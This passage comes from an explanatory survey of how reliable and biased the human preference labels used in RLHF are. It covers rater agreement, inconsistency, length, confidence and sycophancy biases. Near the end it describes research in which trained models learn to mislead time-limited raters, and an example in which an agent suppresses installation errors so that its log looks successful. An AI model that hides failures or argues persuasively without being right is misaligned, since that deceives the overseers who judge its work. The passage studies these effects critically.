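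NVIDIA's kappas are far higher than the others, but NVIDIA calculated the highest ones after removing much of the disagreement. For HelpSteer2, three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three differed widely. Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings closest to one another, then dropped about 10% of the items because even those ratings were too far apart. In total, they and their supplier discarded about half the ratings. Some of the improvement was real, because they also clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases and removed unreliable raters, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

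In an extreme case, this effect can produce perfect agreement from random labels. If five people label every item by tossing a coin, at least three labels per item must match, so a developer who keeps the three that agree best will report 100% agreement. The effect is much weaker in HelpSteer2, because it uses a five-point scale and fewer raters per item, but it still inflates agreement. A kappa of 0.79 or 0.89 measures agreement among only the labels that were kept, and a fresh group of raters would probably agree less.

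### What an agreement rate implies

With some assumptions, a developer can work out from an agreement rate how good a single label is. Suppose each pair has a consensus label, the one that most of a very large group of raters would choose, and that each rater gives it with probability p. If all raters err equally often and independently, two of them agree when both give the consensus label or both miss it:

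$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agreement rate of 73% then means that p is about 0.84. The majority of three raters gives the consensus label if all three do or exactly two do, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 93%. For an agreement rate of 63%, one rater gives the consensus label about 76% of the time and a majority of three about 85%. (This is only a rough guide for Anthropic's 63%, which compares raters with researchers and so treats the two groups as equally error-prone.)

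These figures may be too optimistic, because raters tend to make mistakes on the same hard pairs. Agreement of 73% could also arise if raters always agreed on 46% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 54%. In that case more raters would not help, because there would be no consensus to find on the pairs where they chose at random.

OpenAI's summarisation data offer a partial test of whether raters disagree because they make independent errors or because their choices are coin tosses. On comparisons that several people had labelled, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. We would expect about 78% if the errors were independent, and no increase if the disagreements were coin tosses. Extra raters could therefore correct many of the disagreements in these data. Agreement also varied with the rater's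 proficiency and the difficulty of the comparison, from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

OpenAI's researchers also agreed with one another about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison, compared with 65% to 80% otherwise. The discussions may have helped them notice things they had missed, though some may have deferred to a confident colleague. Stiennon and colleagues still collected only one label for most pairs, because they wanted to label as many pairs as possible.

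### The same rater on two occasions

Agreement between raters does not show whether a rater would give the same label again. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that some labels do not record a preference at all. It draws on the work of Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to some political survey questions had little relation to their answers months later. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but gave answers anyway, which Converse called "non-attitudes". In other cases, people construct a preference when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind, so a change of wording can change the answer.

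Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms*. PRISM participants used a slider to rate answers to their own prompts. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100, and deliberately included many borderline cases. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 *PluriHarms* pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

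Both figures are imperfect measures of how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers, so in about half the pairs the answers differed and the rater may have had good reason to score them differently. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. It is 54.9% in an appendix that uses a much larger pool of PRISM pairs with the same similarity threshold.

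The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers judged that one prompt was in fact more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points between the two prompts. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The rewording also lowered the average score from about 80 to 65. If the two requests are equivalent, that drop is a bias the raters share, and adding more raters would not remove it.

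The best evidence of inconsistency comes from 44 PRISM cases in which a person gave the same answer, by the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. One person gave an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache both an 89 and a 15.

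The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. They attributed 14 to constructed preferences. For example, a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received an 87 and a 54, and such an answer might seem either balanced or evasive. Another four looked like inattention or confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

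This sample is small, and because it contains only inconsistent cases, it can't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depends on what the researchers thought people could plausibly have views about. Even the greeting scores might have an explanation, since PRISM's participants saw up to four answers to an opening message at once, and a plain greeting could look poor next to a warmer one.

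### Whether inconsistency changes the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent ratings do not always cancel out in a large group, as random noise largely would. They measured each PluriHarms rater's consistency by comparing how much the person's ratings varied within a theme, such as harm to children, with how much they varied across random groups of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half.

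The researchers then simulated a small project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They report that removing the less consistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but it is unclear how they got this figure. Their appendix counts 17 flipped prompts out of 150 (11.3%) when only the more consistent raters vote, and 11 when only the less consistent ones do. The two counts together make 18.7%.

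Either figure would matter to a developer who uses five raters per item, but the result concerns harm, not helpfulness, and labels on borderline prompts flip easily. The measure of consistency may also penalise careful raters. Prompts on the same theme in PluriHarms range from mild to severe, so a rater who distinguishes between them will look less consistent than one who gives every prompt about children a harm score of 95. That alone could produce the link between consistency and higher harm scores.

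Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether removing or down-weighting such raters improves a reward model. In OpenAI's summarisation project, leaving out the raters with poorer agreement did not help.

One objection is that statisticians could handle all this with a richer noise model, such as one that gives each rater a separate error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a non-attitude contains no information about values and a constructed preference contains some, so a developer should discard non-attitudes but might keep constructed preferences. They add that a standard noise model does not predict that errors will lean towards leniency. Another objection is that inconsistencies average out in large datasets. They reply that averaging can't be relied on to remove errors that depend on the wording or the type of content.

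A simpler explanation is that raters weren't paying attention. The researchers respond that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. This is persuasive for the reworded prompts but less so for the greeting, where moving the slider carelessly would also explain the scores.

They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each would add $250 to the $5,000 budget. They suggest placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that raters don't just remember their first answer. They accept that human preferences may matter less as developers turn to rewards that a program can check, but argue that people still shape what counts as helpful or safe. They agree that nobody knows how common these problems are in commercial datasets or how much the problems affect trained models.

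### An audit by reward models

Most published datasets do not contain enough repeated items to estimate how many labels are wrong. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) instead used eight reward models with high scores on RewardBench. Each model scored both answers in every comparison in Anthropic's data and counted as a vote for the answer it scored higher.

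All eight models matched the rater's choice in 37.1% of the comparisons. Between one and three matched it in 18.7%, and none did in 7.1%, so three or fewer models matched 25.8% of the labels. That share was 21.0% in the helpfulness half of the data and 39.0% in the harmlessness half. Some of these low-agreement labels are plainly wrong. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the rater preferred a reply that suggested talking to the dog and letting it say what it needed. The rejected reply suggested a dog bed, a pillow and toys.

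Reward models are a doubtful standard, so we can't conclude that a quarter of the labels are wrong. The models were themselves trained on preference labels, often ones produced by GPT-4. If several of them were trained on similar data, they may share the same mistakes, and their eight votes are then much weaker evidence than eight independent judgements.

RewardBench, which Yeh and colleagues used to select the committee, has flaws. Wang and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the correct answers to RewardBench's mathematics items are formatted differently from the incorrect ones, so a model can score well by recognising the format. GPT-4 also decided which response counted as correct in some of the harder chat items, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

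To check the committee against people, Yeh and colleagues had three annotators relabel 160 comparisons, 40 from each of four levels of committee support. The annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The more models had agreed with the original label, the more often the annotators did too. But in the harmlessness half, they often found both responses bad, for example because both gave usable advice on cheating in an exam. Anthropic's raters had to choose one anyway, so a lack of committee support for such a label shows little about the rater.

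So reward models seem useful for finding labels that people should check again, but not for deciding which labels are right. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the models' scores may not match what people prefer.

A model can match a group's average score more closely than a single person does. In *HumanAgencyBench*, the alpha between OpenAI's o3 and the average human score was 0.583, compared with 0.320 between a typical crowdworker and the average of the others. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they reviewed cases where it and the crowdworkers disagreed. They suggest that the crowdworkers may have lacked time or knowledge of the subject.

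### Mistakes and differences of taste

Raters may disagree because one of them has made a mistake, or because they want different things from an answer. In *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) separate annotation errors, such as a misread instruction or a wrong click, from legitimate variation between people. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce the errors, but Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve the variation. They criticise the major public preference datasets for using one rater per item or merging several labels into one.

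Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which kind of disagreement is more common. Excluding pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference, they found that raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They read samples of these pairs and noted one or more likely causes for each.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
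| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors or made-up facts in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer discussed the factors to consider in 356 words and the other made much the same point in 53, so a rater could reasonably prefer either. Even the last row of the table may include disagreements that are not raters' mistakes, because two people can notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters. Mistakes seem to explain only a minority of the disagreements, though the samples were small and the causes are the researchers' interpretation.

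The audit by Yeh and colleagues is compatible with this, although it found that a label almost nobody else supports is often a mistake. Where no reward model backed Anthropic's label and most of their own annotators also rejected it, they put 64% of the cases down to simple mislabelling. But an even split more often reflects taste. Where their annotators disagreed with one another, they attributed only 2% of the cases to mislabelling and nearly all the rest to subjective questions, different criteria and different thresholds for what counts as good enough.

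Merging the labels removes this difference from the reward model's training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on merged HelpSteer2 scores and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 points where raters agreed on the better answer, 0.86 where most raters called it a tie, and 1.34 where raters strongly preferred opposite answers. The reward model separated the contested pairs almost as widely as the clear ones, so a language model trained on its scores would learn to satisfy one group of users.

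A difference of taste should also persist when the same people judge the same pair again, whereas a slip or a non-attitude often will not. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign of people's different values, and they did find systematic patterns, such as higher harm ratings from people with more experience of online toxicity. But the demographic and psychological traits they measured explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when they allowed the traits to interact. Most of the rest came from the prompts, but some could be either personal values or noise, and the data can't separate the two because each person rated each prompt only once. A developer could check by asking the same raters to judge a sample of disputed pairs again a week later. If they make the same choices, the disagreement is probably real.

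### Why high agreement cannot rule out shared bias

If two raters judge independently, they agree equally often whether each chooses the truly better answer with probability p or 1 − p. For example, they would agree 73% of the time if each were right 84% of the time, and also if each were right 16% of the time. In the second case, a majority of three would be right only about 7% of the time. Nobody expects raters to be wrong that often across a whole dataset, but they could be on particular kinds of question.

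Suppose that on 90% of pairs each rater picks the better answer 95% of the time. The other 10% contain an answer with an attractive flaw, such as a confident false claim, and on these each rater picks the worse answer 95% of the time. Two raters will agree on 90.5% of pairs of either kind, which is higher than any percentage in the table of published rates. A single rater will be right on 86% of all pairs, and a majority of three on about 89%. Adding more raters brings the majority's accuracy closer to 90% but never above it, because the extra votes make the majority more likely to pick the worse answer on the flawed pairs.

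Testing the same rater twice does not reveal consistent bias either. A person who is always misled by confident claims, or who always takes "helpful" to mean "detailed", will make the same judgement next week. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks cannot detect people who interpret a criterion in their own way but apply it consistently.

To find a bias that raters share, a developer needs evidence other than more judgements of the same kind. For example, Anthropic's raters often rewarded dead web links, and clicking on a link would have shown that it didn't work.

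## Finding out what the labels reward

In 2019, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters saw four summaries at a time and picked the best, and the main models trained on 60,000 of these choices. OpenAI told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), the model learned to copy. Only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries were new, compared with 91.7% before this training and 96.7% in summaries written by people.

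Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries from the fine-tuned model accurate, against 6 of 30 from the original model. But accuracy alone doesn't explain the raters' choices. They also strongly preferred an article's first three sentences to a summary written by a person, even though the researchers found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI concluded that raters wanted to work fast and could do so by selecting whichever summary copied. Its quality checks often didn't catch such problems until training had finished, partly because new labels had to come back within about 30 minutes.

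For its next summarisation project, published in 2020, OpenAI managed its raters much more closely. It hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary, so they had less reason to rush. The researchers read many summaries themselves before explaining to the contractors what made a good one. They also set up an onboarding process, answered questions in a chat room, held one-to-one video calls and monitored how often the contractors' judgements matched their own.

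The raters still tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models came to write the longest ones allowed. Raters preferred one model's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, but only 65% after OpenAI controlled for length. A developer therefore needs to check what the labels reward even when its raters are well managed. It can do this before selecting any training data, using labels it already has.

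### Regressing the choice on features

One method starts with pairs of answers that raters have already judged. For each pair, the auditor records which answer is longer, has more formatting, sounds more confident or agrees more with the user. A program can count words and bullet points, and a language model can judge the rest. Each feature gets a value x of +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. A logistic regression then finds the coefficients β that best predict the raters' choices:

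$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots))}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a weighted sum of visible differences in place of the difference between two scores.

The regression includes several features at once because they tend to occur together. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, exactly one answer contains a bulleted list, and raters chose that answer 610 times. In 800 of the pairs, the answer with the list was also the longer one, and it won 65% of the time. In the other 200 it was the shorter one, and it won only 45% of the time. The coefficients must therefore satisfy

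$$\beta_{list} + \beta_{length} = \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} = 0.62 \qquad \beta_{list} - \beta_{length} = \ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} = -0.20$$

which gives 0.21 for lists and 0.41 for length. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the number by which the feature multiplies the odds of being chosen. For lists this is 1.23, so if two answers are equally long, the one with a list has odds of 1.23 to 1, or a 55% chance. For length it is 1.51, or a 60% chance. About half of the apparent taste for lists was really a taste for length, or for something else that longer answers provide.

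The same coefficient can change the probability by a different number of percentage points for different pairs. If an answer's other qualities gave it odds of 3 to 1 (75%), adding the list would raise those odds to 3.7 to 1 (79%).

A developer that filters answers by score can adapt the method by having the regression predict whether an answer scored high enough to keep, using features of that answer alone. In either version, the regression can only account for features that someone recorded. If longer answers are also better informed and nobody recorded that, the regression will attribute the effect of better information to length.

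*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as politeness, logical soundness and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so the features seem to include most of what a reward model could learn from these labels.

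No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, though strong selection can make a small bias much larger. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, even when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or removed another feature. An authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. Raters also favoured truthful responses, all else being equal, but GPT-4 judged which response was more truthful, so any falsehood it failed to detect would have counted as truthful.

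### Features nobody thought to list

An auditor who chooses the features in advance will miss any that nobody suspects. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds them in the data. An embedding model turns each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the method subtracts one list from the other to represent how the responses differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that must reconstruct its input from a few active features, then learns 32 common kinds of difference. About four of these apply to a typical pair.

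At this point each feature is only a column of numbers. A language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop any feature whose description doesn't fit. A regression then estimates how much each feature affects the raters' choices when the responses are equally long.

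Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. On average, the features gave about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. They also fitted the reasons people gave. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries, 60% of the written explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. These are some of the results for datasets labelled by recruited raters:

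| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
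| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |

Anthropic's raters disliked answers that expressed uncertainty, whereas OpenAI's InstructGPT raters apparently favoured hedging. A model trained on Anthropic's labels could learn to never admit doubt, rather than to help where it can.

When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The raters had good reason to mark those responses down, but a reward model might learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant. Auditors therefore need to read some of the pairs behind a coefficient before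 deciding what it means.

The method also has limits. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results provide little evidence about factual accuracy. Labels can only reveal preferences about features that differ between the responses. PRISM's responses came from many models and differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment prompted one model for four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in content. A developer can check which features vary before paying for labels.

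An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, prompts a language model to propose written principles that would explain the raters' choices in a dataset. The principles are easy to read, but Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences.

### Changing one feature at a time

Both kinds of regression use answers that differ in many ways at once, so they can't establish that a particular feature caused the choice. Researchers can instead create pairs of answers that differ in one feature and ask people to judge them.

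Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness affect raters' choices. To test jargon, for example, they had a language model rewrite an answer with more technical terms but the same content, then rewrite that version to remove the jargon. Raters compared the two rewritten versions and never saw the original, because rewriting can leave other traces that would give one side an advantage if only one had been rewritten. An even split would mean that jargon had no overall effect on their choices.

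For each feature, the researchers compared the majority verdict of three people on 100 pairs with the scores of four reward models trained on one public collection of preference data. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36). The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists, which people seem to like about as much as the reward models do.

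The training data may explain some of this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn slight imbalances like these into much stronger preferences. They describe the training labels as human, but the collection combines several datasets, so some labels may not have come from people.

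It is also hard to change only one feature of an answer. In the researchers' example of a wordier answer about the benefits of exercise, the longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes of exercise a day and says that exercise lowers cortisol, so a rater might choose it for the extra information. Before using such pairs, a developer should have someone check that both versions make the same claims.

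### Length

Length is the easiest bias to look for, since measuring it requires no judgement. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested a rule that always picks the longer answer. On WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions, the rule matched 55.7% of the labels. A reward model trained on the labels matched only 61.5%, so the rule achieved about half of the model's improvement over guessing. The researchers then discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, and a new reward model trained on the rest matched only 52.6%.

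The bias became stronger in the reward model. Among eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs it learned most confidently, and when it was confidently wrong, the shorter answer had usually won. Reinforcement learning on its scores then raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in score remained.

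They also trained a model with a reward based only on length, which was highest at a target of 156 tokens. This model beat the supervised model it started from 56% of the time, almost as often as the model trained with the real reward model did (58%). AI judges made these comparisons, and they may favour length themselves. But picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained model's, so training for length had apparently improved the answers in other ways too.

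### Confidence

A confident answer might deserve a higher rating if confidence usually accompanies knowledge. To find out whether confidence misleads raters, an auditor needs to know which answers are wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries. The models had hidden instructions to be cautious in some cases and assertive in others. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked errors in the answers. The researchers themselves carefully checked 300 answers across all the styles they tested.

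| Style | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The cautious answers may have contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers were not entirely neutral, and they checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their error rates are rough. Still, the crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

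Errors that raters noticed had little effect on their overall scores. In a separate experiment with 900 answers, one group marked ten types of error while another scored overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. But in the experiment on style, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived quality, although better answers may also seem more assertive.

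Asking raters about each quality separately does not entirely solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues gave some raters answers written for a different prompt. The raters rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though the mismatch did not change whether the facts were true. A bad first impression seems to have affected the other ratings. An auditor who uses raters' judgements of accuracy as a feature will carry this error into the regression.

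### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people prefer agreement to correction. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They paired a response that corrected the user and explained why with one that agreed persuasively, chosen from 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was more plausible.

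The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so a wish to have their own views confirmed probably doesn't explain their choices. Some were probably persuaded by a false claim they could not check. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the persuasive agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time, but it usually scored an explained correction above the agreement. Much of the agreement's advantage over the bare correction therefore seems to have come from its detail. On the most plausible misconceptions, though, the agreement still beat the explained correction 45% of the time.

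Neither experiment shows whether raters favour agreement when the user is right. An audit by researchers at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026), separates cases where the user is right from cases where the user is wrong. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. On a sample of 299 items, the model's judgements matched the human majority 92% of the time.

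In 18,060 examples from Anthropic's data, the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5% of cases and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. In Community Alignment the gap was only 1.5 points. The gap in Anthropic's data was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. For these invalid claims, raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable response.

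These results weaken the idea that people simply like models to flatter users. They don't rule out a bias towards flattery in the labels, since Anthropic's gap for contested moral claims was 14.7 points, as large as for valid factual ones. The gaps are also raw differences, so some of the preference may be for other qualities of the more agreeable responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a dataset that mostly rewards agreement with valid claims could teach a model that agreement in general is rewarded.

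### Valued features and misleading cues

Raters who favour longer or warmer answers may have good reasons. A longer answer can include a step the user would otherwise have missed, and someone who has just lost a job may need kindness as well as advice. A positive coefficient for length or warmth does not show whether that feature helped the user or merely impressed the rater, but other evidence can.

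If people still prefer a feature when the content stays the same, they probably value the feature itself. People do prefer lists in the controlled pairs, although Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs. A developer might reasonably let users choose the format instead of treating the majority's taste as correct.

A useful feature should also affect ratings more where it does more good. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length until answers began to repeat themselves, which suggests that raters wanted the extra content and not just more words. In Anthropic's data, agreeing with the user helps a response more when the user's factual claim is valid than when a moral or interpersonal claim is invalid. Votes on the public site Chatbot Arena show the opposite pattern, with gaps of 14.2 and 23.4 points.

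A more direct test is to compare confidence with facts that the rater's impression cannot change. Confidence fails this test, because assertive answers contained more errors even though crowdworkers saw fewer in them. On the same test, copying in the 2019 summaries was a good sign of accuracy but a poor sign that a summary conveyed the main point.

A developer can also test whether raters' preferences change when they examine answers more closely. Hosking and colleagues had some people check answers for specific errors before giving an overall score. These people's scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the scores of people who had no checklist. Raters may care about errors but not look for them unprompted, or the checklist may have led them to care about those errors.

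Less evidence exists on warmth. The closest test is Bharadwaj and colleagues' test of sycophancy, which added praise and agreement to answers. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. But these people were strangers judging replies to invented opinions, such as that modern art is lazy, and people who need comfort might choose differently. Rewarding warmth also carries a risk, even where users value it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

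A developer could use two sets of answer pairs about personal problems to test whether warmth misleads raters. In the first set, both answers give the same sound advice, but one is warmer. In the second, the warmer answer contains a serious mistake and the cooler one is correct. If raters choose the warmer answer only in the first set, they value warmth but still notice the mistakes. If they also choose it in the second, the developer needs to correct the labels before using them to select training data.

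## Judging answers that raters cannot check

A rater who prefers an answer with a serious mistake may have been unable to notice the mistake, perhaps because they lacked time to read the source, didn't know the subject well, or couldn't see the evidence. The rater can still judge whether the answer seems right, so the label records how convincing it was. Assertive wording, a well-chosen quotation, or a program that runs without errors can make an answer convincing. Training on such labels could make a model more persuasive without making it right more often.

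### An experiment with timed raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks that have known answers. In the first, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and argued for its choice. Using the passage, the question and the model's argument, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program solved a problem. They could write their own tests and run the program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

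The raters judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. For the reading task, the researchers ran RLHF twice, using one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

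| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that raters judged correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise. The models' correctness barely changed. With the first reward model, raters were wrong more than half the time after training.

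The raters do not seem to have become careless. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers rewarded a model for actual correctness instead, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

A higher approval rate can look like progress when raters are only accepting more wrong answers. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right, and that raters accept 56 of those and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. The training set then contains 68 answers, of which 18% are wrong. If the wrong answers become more persuasive and raters accept 20 of them, the training set grows to 76 answers, of which 26% are wrong, though the model is no more accurate.

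### What survives the criticism

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in this experiment's training code. In the reading task, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before the language model received it. When they checked the shortened passages with GPT-4o, it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. Because the language model usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, the language model could learn little except how to be persuasive.

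Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. With the original code, reward again rose while accuracy slipped, and their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. Next, they gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model that could process it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance without falling. Most of the gain therefore came from the full passage, but the original decline also depended on the older model or how it was prompted.

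Wen and colleagues told the critics that the missing information was part of the design, because real raters can't check long texts either. Simulating that limitation is reasonable, but their paper doesn't mention it and describes the training as standard practice.

The measurements of the human raters are still valid, because the raters had the whole passage, and they still accepted many more wrong answers after the training. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce arguments that mislead people who are short of time, but poor evidence that ordinary RLHF does this or of how large the effect would be. The programming result is somewhat more reliable. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read, but nobody has rerun that task with these faults corrected.

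The critics did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether raters could spot the 28% of answers that the corrected model still got wrong. They consider the underlying risk plausible, especially for future models.

### When raters see only part of what happened

A rater with plenty of time and knowledge can still lack information. Models now run commands and search the web, but the person judging them may see only a summary or a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

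In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. It can run the second installation normally or with an extra instruction that suppresses error messages. Suppose the driver is worth 1 point to the user, CUDA is worth 10, a failed installation costs 5, and hiding the failure costs 1 more. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there, which is worth 1, or it may have failed to install CUDA and hidden the error, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely will value the log at their average, −2.

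| What the agent did | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed both | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| Failed to install CUDA and showed the error | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| Failed to install CUDA and hid the error | One success | −5 | −2 |
| Stopped after the driver | One success | 1 | −2 |

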